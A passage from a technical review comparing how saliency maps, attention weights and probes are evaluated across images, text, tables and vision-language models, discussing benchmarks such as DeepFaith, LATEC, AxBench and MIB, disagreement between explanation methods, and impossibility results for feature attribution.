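Standardising also magnifies tiny differences. All three methods found the planted patches on ResNet-50 almost perfectly, with scores of 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998, but standardising turns these into about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Grad-CAM's total of 1.2 comes almost entirely from that gap of one or two thousandths. Without the planted-patch scores, its total would be about 0 and SmoothGrad would lead with about 0.5.

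### DeepFaith: images, text and tables

The DeepFaith benchmark, by Guo and colleagues, also covers tables. It has six image tasks (three networks, each on ImageNet and on retina scans), four text tasks (two networks, each on film reviews and news articles) and two table tasks. One table network predicts a person's age group from eight columns of health data, and the other predicts a wholesale customer's type from seven columns.

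Guo and colleagues rank the methods on ten measures, most of which remove features and check how the output changes, and average the ranks. They test 15 methods on images and nine on text and tables, so comparing ranks across modalities requires rescaling them. The table below uses (mean rank − 1)/(number of methods − 1), averaged over the tasks in each modality. A score of 0 means first on every measure, and 1 means last on every measure.

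| Method | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith's own explainer | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Plain gradient | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The plain gradient ranks near the bottom on images but in the upper half on tables, while KernelSHAP ranks lower on tables than on images. KernelSHAP's drop is odd because Shapley values suit tables best. It probably happened because Guo and colleagues used only ten samples per explanation. The tabular data has seven columns, which form 128 subsets, and a small network could run all of them in moments. LIME also had ten samples, compared with 3,000 in Bastings and colleagues' test with planted words. The rankings therefore reflect the particular settings more than the methods.

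The measures have the same names across modalities, but the procedures differ. Each step removes 3,136 pixels from an image, ten tokens from a text or one column from a table. At that rate, nothing is left of a 224 by 224 pixel image after 16 steps. "Infidelity" is a squared difference in M4 and a correlation in DeepFaith, so a low value is good in M4 and bad in DeepFaith.

Averaging hides conflicts between metrics here too. For the transformer that classifies film reviews, KernelSHAP has the best insertion score of the nine methods (0.819) but the worst deletion score (0.655).

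Some of the data may also be unreliable. On the health table, the explainer ranks age as the main reason for the predicted age group, which suggests that one of the network's input columns contained the answer. The appendix lists the same 150 scores for two different image tasks, so at least one set must be wrong.

### Is DeepFaith's evaluation circular?

DeepFaith's explainer is a neural network. To train it, Guo and colleagues first explained each input with the existing methods. They scored every explanation on the ten measures and discarded any that fell in roughly the lowest 13% to 22% on even one. The explainer learned to imitate the rest. Later in training, the emphasis shifted to making the summed scores of a set of features correlate with the change in output when that set is removed. Four of the ten test measures are correlations of this kind.

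The evaluation is partly circular because it ranks an explainer trained for these measures against methods that were not. Guo and colleagues did test the explainer on new inputs, so it could not succeed by memorising. Good scores were not guaranteed either. On the retina scans, when the explainer for a Vision Transformer was trained only on the second goal, its deletion score was 0.830, far worse than the 0.356 it reached with both goals. The explainer's first places, two of which it shares with older methods, show that a network can learn to do well on the measures, but not whether the measures capture faithfulness.

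Guo and colleagues prove that one ideal explanation would get the best possible score on all ten measures, and they use it as a substitute for the missing correct answer. The proof assumes that such an explanation exists, but for some models it doesn't. For example, suppose a model counts the animals in a photograph of a cat and a dog, where each animal covers two patches and either patch is enough to find it.

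- Removing both cat patches, C1 and C2, lowers the count by 1, while removing C1 and D1 changes nothing. The ideal scores must therefore give C2 more than D1.
- Removing both dog patches, D1 and D2, lowers the count by 1, while removing C2 and D2 changes nothing. The ideal scores must therefore give D1 more than C2.

No set of scores can do both. This kind of redundancy is common in photographs and in long reviews, where several phrases may express the same opinion.

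A planted-answer test would be a more independent check. A randomisation test would be awkward to apply to DeepFaith, because the trained explainer takes only the input and does not use the model. Replacing the model's weights with random numbers would leave the maps unchanged unless the explainer was retrained.

### Photographs, scans and point clouds

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present LATEC, a computer vision benchmark. It applies 17 explanation methods and 20 evaluation measures to flat images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. They left out language because it has its own methods and measures, which in their view makes a large comparison infeasible.

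They also compared ranks instead of raw scores, which they say have no meaning of their own. They criticise averaging normalised scores from a few measures, and cite Li and colleagues as an example. The table gives the mean rank over LATEC's faithfulness measures. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline inputs.

| Method | Images (of 17) | Volumes (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
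|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12.8 | – |

LIME ranks last on images and first on point clouds. Klein and colleagues attribute this to images and volumes having more features, and to LIME depending there on how a program divides the input into regions. They recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it "consistently" ranks near the top. Their figures support that for images and volumes, but a mean rank of 8.0 out of 14 is slightly below the middle.

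A method can also have a middling mean rank when no single measure ranks it near the middle. Chefer and colleagues' relevance-based attention method has a mean rank of 7.5 on images, the same as Integrated Gradients, but it ranks first on three of the eleven faithfulness measures and 16th or 17th on three others. Klein and colleagues tested how often the measures agreed about a method more closely than random rankings would. For faithfulness on images, they did so in 44% of cases on average, ranging from all cases for Expected Gradients to none for occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time.

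Klein and colleagues found that rankings of methods on one dataset are usually similar on others of the same modality. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), which compares eleven methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, gives reason to doubt this. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank is 4.5 on ImageNet and 8.5 on one set of organ scans, while SmoothGrad's is 4.8 on ImageNet and 2.0 on retina scans. Part of the instability comes from averaging ranks over six measures. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM ranks first on insertion and last on deletion. Two of the six measures also match exactly for every method, so the average counts one result twice.

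A common unit would make some of these comparisons more direct. The wavelet coefficients that Kasmi and colleagues use as features exist for sound, images and volumes, because these are all signals sampled at regular intervals. They don't exist for tables, whose columns have no such order, or for text, whose words are ordered but have no numerical values to decompose.

### When two methods disagree about one prediction

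Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 have often found that the methods disagree. All but one said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP gives Shapley values.

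What the data scientists do compare is which features come out on top, in what order and with what sign. One described a loan refusal for which one method counted bankruptcy as a reason for refusing and another counted it as a reason against. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

One study measured disagreement among six explanation methods on four datasets, using models for tables, text and images, and found it was frequent in every modality. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers about how to resolve a disagreement were either a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

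The finding that explanations disagree in every modality is well supported, but the amount of disagreement is hard to compare across modalities. Two lists of the top five columns in a seven-column table must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. Random lists of five tokens from a 200-token review would average 0.025. An agreement of 0.6 is therefore the lowest possible score for the table but 24 times the chance level for the review.

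### Shared measures or stated tasks?

Like Li and colleagues, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) think that common measures will make methods comparable. For *Unifying VXAI*, the review behind the DFKI catalogue of measures, they collected 362 publications that introduce or use automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups. They classify each group by the type of explanation, how much the test depends on a particular model or dataset, and the quality it is meant to capture, such as fidelity to the model or stability under small changes. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 measures, often under inconsistent names.

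Sorting measures into groups helps two teams tell whether they measured the same thing, which they need to know before comparing results. But it doesn't put the measures on one scale. Even deletion and insertion scores, which are closely related, led to opposite conclusions about KernelSHAP on the same film reviews.

Chaszczewicz is more pessimistic and describes a pattern with three stages. First, researchers introduce a method and show that it works in a simple setting. Then a harder test exposes its limits. Finally, further tests contradict one another, and nobody can say which version to use for which purpose. Saliency maps for images went through these stages in the dispute over randomisation tests, and attention weights for text went through them in the dispute over whether attention is explanation.

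Chaszczewicz's third case concerns networks that process graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. Researchers first tested explainers for these networks on artificial graphs containing a planted shape, such as a small house. Others then showed that the tests had flaws. For example, a network can recognise one class by the absence of evidence for the other, and never use the planted shape. Later comparisons gave conflicting results. SubgraphX, an explainer designed for graphs, did better in some, and gradient methods did better in others. One team drew up a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but when they tried it on a new dataset, the best method was not in the tree.

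Three chosen cases can't prove that every method will follow this course, and none involves tables. Chaszczewicz attributes the problem to researchers developing methods without saying what task they should serve. On this view, a general-purpose explanation with no guarantee for the task is another black box.

The mathematical support for that position comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem has four conditions:

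- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the output minus the average output for the baseline.
- It is also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to take any relevant shape inside that range and simple bent-line shapes outside it.

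Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet the first two conditions, and moderately sized neural networks meet the last. The proof assumes continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values.

Suppose a lender wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. The applicant earns 40,000 euros and the baseline is 38,000. Four models that use only income give these scores, with straight lines in between:

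| Model | Score at 38,000 | at 39,000 | at 40,000 | at 41,000 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rising near 40,000 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| B, falling near 40,000 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| C, flat near 40,000 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| D, rising near 40,000 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.40 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 40,000 minus the score at 38,000. Models A, B and C therefore get the same attribution, although they behave differently near the applicant. Models A and D get attributions with opposite signs, although they behave identically there. The plain gradient correctly shows whether the score is rising, falling or flat.

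The theorem turns this into a limit on any rule that looks only at the attribution. Let p be the rule's lowest chance of being right about any rising model, and q its lowest chance of being right about any falling one. Then

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1, with p = q = 0.5. The same limit applies to distinguishing a model that uses a feature from one that ignores it.

This rules out a guarantee for every model, but it doesn't show that Integrated Gradients or SHAP misleads users about most trained networks. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, LIME, attention weights or probes. It also doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope can't change between the baseline and the applicant, or to questions about the baseline itself. If a user wants to know how the score would change at an income of exactly 38,000, the attribution of 0.20 is correct.

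Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight table and image datasets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution could be used to predict the direction of the effect, or whether there would be much effect at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less damaging because the feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know the effect of a small change to one pixel.

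The evidence from the benchmarks favours stating the task first. A deletion score measures which features lower the output fastest when a particular replacement takes their place, so a ranking on that score alone is meaningful. M4, DeepFaith and LATEC each average several such measures, which makes the winner depend on the mix. Shared measures are still necessary, because a theorem about the worst case can't establish how often a method fails on real networks.

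Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly once the task is clear, by running it many times on changed inputs. For the loan applicant, two extra predictions, at 39,000 and 41,000 euros, are enough to show how a small change affects the result. A review or a photograph takes more work, because someone first has to decide which changes to the wording or image count as small.

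## Can saliency, attention and probes be scored against one another?

M4, DeepFaith and LATEC compare saliency methods with one another, and sometimes with maps made from attention, but not with probes. It is hard to score all three tools with one test, even within one modality, because they measure different things, so the comparison has to start from what the user wants to find out.

### Ranking the words that mattered

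According to Bastings and Filippova, most papers that use attention as an explanation aim to show a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction, even if they don't state this aim. They see no case for using attention for this purpose, because saliency methods address exactly this question and a developer needs a faithful answer more than a plausible one. Attention is easy to extract, but so are gradients, which take only one line of code and one backward pass. They also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to make them the standard could use them instead.

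Machine translation seems the most favourable case for attention, since the weights often link a word to its translation. Yet in a 2019 study by Ding, Xu and Koehn, cited by Bastings and Filippova, saliency methods matched words to their translations more accurately than attention did.

Attention is still useful for other questions. Bastings and Filippova accept that researchers may want to know what attention itself does, and cite work that identified distinct functions for different transformer heads. In some table models, attention between rows also shows which labelled examples a prediction draws on, and column scores can't show this. Bastings and Filippova also concede that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense, since it reveals little about how the words combine.

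The argument seems right for raw attention weights and this one aim. It is weaker against methods that multiply the weights by gradients, because these already account for the effect on the output. It also doesn't apply to probes, since a probe for parts of speech doesn't rank words by importance.

### Two methods can agree and both be wrong

Jain and Wallace counted weak agreement with gradients as evidence against attention. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) applied the same test to saliency methods. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values on five text datasets, using a recurrent network and a small transformer, DistilBERT. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

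| Average Kendall's τ | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Among saliency methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between saliency methods and attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On DistilBERT, where attention rollout was used instead of the raw weights, the saliency methods agreed less with one another than with attention. By that standard, anyone who rejects attention because it disagrees with gradients would have to reject the gradients too. Agreement also depended heavily on the type of network. On film-review sentences, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05 for DistilBERT. Krishna and colleagues suspect something similar for tables, where disagreement also seemed to grow with model complexity.

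Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods can't measure their quality unless the correct ranking is known. One reason is that several rankings may be equally faithful. If one sentence contains "asleep" and the next contains "running", the contradiction comes from both words together, and neither is more important. Two methods can also agree on the outline of a bird because both multiply by pixel values, even if neither depends on what the network learned.

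### Changing the part that a tool picks out

A more direct test is to change something in the network and see whether its behaviour changes as the tool predicted. Barez and colleagues propose this as part of a common framework for evaluating methods that study a network's internals. They define the effect of a part S on an input x as

s(S, x) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M measures the behaviour of interest, such as the score of the correct answer. A tool does well if its scores for different parts correlate with these effects. The part can be a word, an attention head or a direction in a hidden representation, so in principle all three tools can take the test.

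In the two-token head from the beginning, the output falls by 1 when we set what gradient times input picks out to zero. It doesn't change when we do the same to what attention or the probe picks out. These results are in the same unit, but they still depend on what replaces the original values, as deleting token 1 showed.

A large effect isn't enough either, since some parts of a network affect everything it does. Barez and colleagues therefore also measure *specificity*, the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Suppose erasing a probe's direction for sentiment lowers accuracy by 20 points each on film reviews and two unrelated tasks. The specificity is 20/60, or one third, because erasing the direction affects sentiment no more than it affects either of the other tasks. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because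 the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### AxBench: finding a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested probes, gradient methods and several alternatives on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma language models. In the first test, *concept detection*, each method had to separate passages that contain a concept from passages that don't. Some passages without the concept were deliberately difficult. For baseball, one might mention a bat in a cave.

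The second test, *steering*, is an intervention in which Wu and colleagues added a multiple of a method's direction to the model's hidden representations while it answered an ordinary instruction. Another language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

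The table includes *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a hidden representation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number represents a feature inside the network, and many of these features respond to one recognisable topic.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average representations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
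| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.246 | – |

The probe is among the best methods at detecting concepts but the worst at steering. The difference between averages detects concepts equally well and steers more than twice as well. The earlier zebra example suggests why, because adding the classifier's direction would have removed brightness as well as adding stripes, while the difference between the averages contained only stripes. A language model's representation has thousands of dimensions, so adding a probe's direction may have many such side effects.

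The two rows for sparse autoencoders also show that how well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it can produce that concept. Choosing the feature that detected a concept best raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

The gradient methods' poor scores are largely due to the set-up. An AUROC of 0.246 is much worse than guessing, and ranking the passages in reverse would give 0.754. Wu and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect each concept, took the gradient of its output at every token and added up the absolute values. Without the signs, a token can score highly because it is evidence against the concept. A classifier that is already certain may also have small gradients, as in the example of the function that levels off. The classifier's output would have been a more natural detector than its gradients. The test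 also doesn't measure how well a method identifies the words that influenced a prediction, which is what saliency methods are for.

Wu and colleagues treat the gradient methods as inapplicable to steering. A list of token scores does not itself provide a direction to add, although the steering method GrAInS uses attributions to help construct one. AxBench doesn't score attention weights in either test.

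The steering scores also depend on how the researcher chooses the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled sparse-autoencoder features by matching their activity to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Features chosen this way steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but worse than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only features that did well on an indirect measure of steering ability, while Wu and colleagues fixed their 500 concepts in advance. The result therefore shows that some of these features steer well, but not that a user could find one for any given concept.

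### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark around interventions. Its first part asks which connections between a language model's components matter for a task, such as naming the person who receives a gift in a short story. Each method ranks the connections. The test keeps those at the top and replaces whatever passes through the others with values from a contrasting prompt, for example one with different names. The share of the model's behaviour that survives is

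f = (m(kept connections) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none))

where m is the difference between the scores of the two competing answers. The error is the average distance between f and 1 over many numbers of kept connections, so 0 is best. These are the errors on the gift task:

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
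| Attribution patching (gradient times input) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Replacing each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

The formulas behind two common saliency methods do very well here, although they score connections instead of words. *Information flow routes*, which links two components if one's output resembles the other's input, does worse than a random ranking on two of the four models.

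Replacing each connection separately isn't always the best method, even though it measures each effect exactly. Because it is slow, Mueller and colleagues could only run it on fewer examples. They also note that separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections change together, as in the fever and cough example.

The choice of replacement values affects scores in this benchmark too. On GPT-2, attribution patching had an error of 0.03 with values from the contrasting prompt and 0.29 with average values. Mueller and colleagues expected this increase because the test itself uses contrasting prompts.

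The second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a hidden representation stores a particular quantity. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 into the tens column, while 30 + 47 involves no carrying. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying that part of the representation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

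The most successful method, *distributed alignment search*, resembles a probe but trains its directions to make such swaps work, not to predict labels. On easy science questions, Mueller and colleagues looked for a representation of the correct answer's position in Gemma-2. Averaged over layers, swaps succeeded in 76% of cases with this method, 63% with selected single coordinates and 54% with selected sparse-autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it trained on the measure used in the test. For the carried digit, it averaged 54% on Llama-3.1, and every method was at chance on Gemma-2. Either the models don't carry a 1 or they store it in a form that these methods can't isolate, and a failed swap doesn't show which.

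Neither part of the benchmark includes ordinary linear probes or raw attention weights as baselines, so its results support gradient formulas but do not rank saliency, attention and probing against one another.

### Attributions and probe weights on the same features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compare saliency and probes more closely in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained a linear classifier on sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2's layer 7 to predict whether a film-review sentence is positive. This classifier is a probe, and its weights give one score per feature. They then applied attribution methods to the classifier's output to get a second set of scores for the same features.

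For the intervention, they increased one feature at a time at the last token, ran the rest of GPT-2, and measured how much the score for "wonderful" rose relative to the score for "awful". The table shows rank correlations over 116 features. In the last three rows, a small neural network replaces the linear classifier.

| Score for each feature | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
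| Attribution, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight, linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Shapley value, small network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, small network | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input, small network | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are identical for a linear classifier, so the first row is a single result. Only the correlations of 0.256, 0.410, 0.279 and 0.278 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Attributions therefore weakly predicted the size of the effects but did not predict their direction, which the probe's weights predicted fairly well.

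The formula for the linear case helps explain the difference:

attribution = weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

The test and background sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between their averages is mostly chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.97 in the test sentences. Its attribution is −0.06 if it averages 1.00 in the background sentences, but 0.04 if it averages 0.95 in a different background sample. The sign changes even though the classifier, including the weight, stays the same. The weight gives the direction in which the classifier's output moves when the feature increases, which is much closer to what a steering experiment tests.

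The size of an attribution is less arbitrary because features with strong, variable activity tend to have larger differences. Xie and Al-Moubayed also increased these features by larger amounts, which could account for part of the 0.256.

Attributions for single sentences avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active features from one sentence at a time. For the linear classifier, the sentence's own attributions had an average correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.31 for the averaged attributions.

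The attributions also explain a different model from the one being tested. They are exactly right about the linear classifier, but the test measures how the intervention changes GPT-2's preference between two words. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately chose this test to find out whether a feature affects GPT-2 itself. A low correlation may therefore mean that GPT-2 uses the features differently from the classifier, rather than that the attribution method is faulty.

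With the small neural network, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than with the measured effects. This supports Neely and colleagues' objection to using agreement between methods as a test. However, the study covered only one model, one layer and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction.

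### Interventions on images and tables

AxBench, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and the sparse-autoencoder study all use language models, and parts of their tests would be hard to apply to images or tables. In text, a contrasting prompt can swap two names and leave every other word unchanged. Turning a cat into a dog in a photograph changes the animal's shape, texture and outline together, so copying values from one picture to the other tests several properties at once. AxBench's steering score is based on rating a written answer, which a classifier of photographs or table rows doesn't produce.

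Table transformers allow interventions inside the network, such as removing a block or making its attention weights equal. Gradient-boosted trees are harder to intervene on because they have no hidden representation where a researcher could add or erase a direction. A researcher can switch off a whole tree, but one tree may test several columns, so it's unclear which explanation the resulting change would confirm. Gradient-boosted trees also have no attention weights, so saliency is the only one of the three tools left to test.

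## What happens when one model reads an image and a text together?

Comparing an attribution for an image with one for a sentence usually means comparing two models with different outputs. A *vision-language model* produces one output from both inputs. It turns an image into tokens, puts them in the same sequence as the tokens of a question, and predicts the answer. If removing an image patch and removing a word each lower the probability of "yes" by 0.1, the two effects have the same unit and come from the same model.

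That solves the problem of output scales. Researchers still have to decide what counts as one feature and what replaces a missing one. If they want to know whether the picture or the question mattered more, they also have to combine the scores within each modality.

### How much credit goes to the image?

An image usually has many more tokens than a question. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, give the example of a small image with 64 tokens and a text with fewer than ten. Suppose 64 patch scores add up to 0.32, the largest being 0.05, and eight word scores add up to 0.24, the largest being 0.10. The text's share of the credit then depends on the rule for combining them:

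| Rule | Image | Text | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.32 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Average | 0.005 | 0.03 | 86% |
| Largest | 0.05 | 0.10 | 67% |

Lin and colleagues tried all three rules on real scores to find posts in two misinformation datasets that a detector could judge from the text or the image alone. They multiplied a vision-language model's attention weights by gradients, combined the resulting scores within each modality, and called a post balanced if the text and image shares differed by less than 25 percentage points. The table shows how many posts each rule classed as text-only.

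| Rule | Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 35% | 29% |
| Average | 99% | 100% |
| Largest | 68% | 64% |

The scores are summed rather than averaged because most image tokens show background, which lowers the average. But the scores are absolute values, so many tiny background scores can add up to a large total.

The sum also came closest to the verdicts of human annotators, who classed 10% of sampled Fakeddit posts and 13% of sampled MMFakeBench posts as text-only. This is weak support, because the annotators judged the posts and not the model. The sum also matched the annotators on only 66% of individual Fakeddit posts and 50% of MMFakeBench posts, while calling every post balanced would have matched them on about 75% and 74%. Two other measures of reliance on a modality also fell below this baseline, and only a majority vote of all three measures exceeded it (79% and 83%).

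Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, avoid the choice between summing and averaging. They cut the image into about as many patches as the text has tokens, usually 36, so both rules give the same share. They then compute a Shapley value for each patch and token and take

text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

where Φ_T is the sum of the absolute values for the text and Φ_I is the sum for the image. They tested four *decoders*, models that write their answer one token at a time, on 100 questions from each dataset. On a standard set of questions about photographs, the text shares were 85%, 87%, 89% and 97%. The image's share rose when the models explained their answers, by between 1 and 30 percentage points, and it rose more when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

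A model with a text share of 90% can still rely heavily on the picture. Suppose the input has four image patches and four words, and the model answers "yes" only if it has all four words and one particular patch. Those five features are equally necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/5, and the text share is 80%. Removing either the image or the question would prevent the model from answering "yes". The text share here reflects how many words the model needs, and Parcalabescu and Frank note that the prompts make their text inputs longer.

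Absolute values also hide the direction of each effect. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, which studies models that call a banana yellow even when the picture shows another colour. They use signed Shapley values to measure how far each feature moves the answer towards the one the model would give from the text alone. They group neighbouring image patches and average the values within each modality. Their bias score is high when the words favour the text-only answer and the image does not counteract them.

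Across nine models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.57 with whether the answer was correct. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest. Part of this relationship may be built in, because the Shapley values add up to the total movement towards the text-only answer, which is wrong in cases like the banana. The result supports using the score as a warning of this kind of error, but doesn't show that the score divides credit correctly among patches and words. The score also can't be converted into a text share, because it measures direction and a text share measures only size.

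### When the model needs both inputs, or either one

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that explaining each modality separately can't show how a model combines the modalities. In one example, a model reads a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and predicts pneumonia. The image map highlights the lungs and the text map highlights "cough", but the maps would look the same whether the model combined the two or relied on the word alone.

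Faithful scores in a common unit would reveal an ignored X-ray, because they would be near zero all over it. But if software scales each map to its own maximum, even an ignored X-ray will have a bright spot. And some differences stay hidden even when the scores are faithful, as these four made-up models show:

| Model | Output with neither input | Image only | Text only | Both | Image's Shapley value | Interaction |
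|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Needs either input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Adds the two effects | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uses only the text | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The *interaction* is the part of the change in output that the two inputs cause together and neither causes alone:

interaction = output with both − output with image only − output with text only + output with neither

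The first three models divide the credit equally, and only the interaction tells them apart.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) make a similar distinction for whole datasets in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*. They divide the information behind a model's answers into four parts: what both inputs provide, what only the image provides, what only the text provides, and *synergy*, which comes only from combining the two. Across 26 models and four datasets, the shared and image-only parts were consistently small. Synergy was high on general visual questions and on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't there. It was lower on medical questions and on another test of false reports, where the text-only part was larger.

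High synergy is compatible with the large text shares that Parcalabescu and Frank found, because Shapley values divide the effect of a combination among its members. In the example with four words and one patch, the text share is 80%, even though neither the text nor the image has any effect alone. The estimates from Xiu and colleagues also depend on a stand-in for the missing input, whose embeddings they replace with random noise with the same average and spread.

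### Do image rankings and word rankings agree?

*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) applied the same removal test to the image patches and the question words of each input. It covered three models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and a small InternVL), three datasets of visual questions, and eight explanation methods plus a random ranking. Each method received one score for removing and restoring patches with the question intact, and another for doing the same to words with the image intact. Each score was the insertion score minus the deletion score. The test heavily blurred removed patches and replaced removed words with padding tokens.

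The two rankings of the methods had a Kendall correlation of −0.06, so they were almost unrelated. The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, and 0.50 on MMStar, whose questions are meant to require the image. Neither figure was statistically significant.

Ky and colleagues attribute the problem to redundancy. If the model can answer from the question alone, its output stays at 1 whichever image patches the test removes or adds. Every ranking of the patches then has a deletion score of 1, the worst possible, and an insertion score of 1, the best possible. The difference between the two scores is always 0, so the test can't distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one.

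That argument is correct, but it may not explain the results. Xiu and colleagues found little redundancy, and POPE was one of their high-synergy datasets. The detailed results point to two other causes:

- On Qwen2.5-VL, the image scores of all nine rankings lay between −0.005 and 0.008 on every dataset. The order of such small numbers is mostly chance.
- On LLaVA-1.5 with RePOPE, the random ranking of words scored −0.633. A new random order for each question should average about 0, because keeping a random 30% of the words leaves the same kind of input as removing a random 70%. One possible cause is a single random order reused for many questions with nearly the same wording.

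The rankings could also differ without either test being wrong, because a method may be good at scoring patches and bad at scoring words.

### The synergy score

To replace the separate tests, Ky and colleagues measure the interaction between the top-ranked patches and the top-ranked words. Let f be the probability of the model's answer, I the image and T the text, and let Iₖ and Tₖ be the highest-ranked share k of each. For deletion, the score at step k is

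f(I without Iₖ, T without Tₖ) − f(I without Iₖ, T) − f(I, T without Tₖ) + f(I, T)

For insertion, it is

f(Iₖ, Tₖ) − f(Iₖ, no text) − f(no image, Tₖ) + f(no image, no text)

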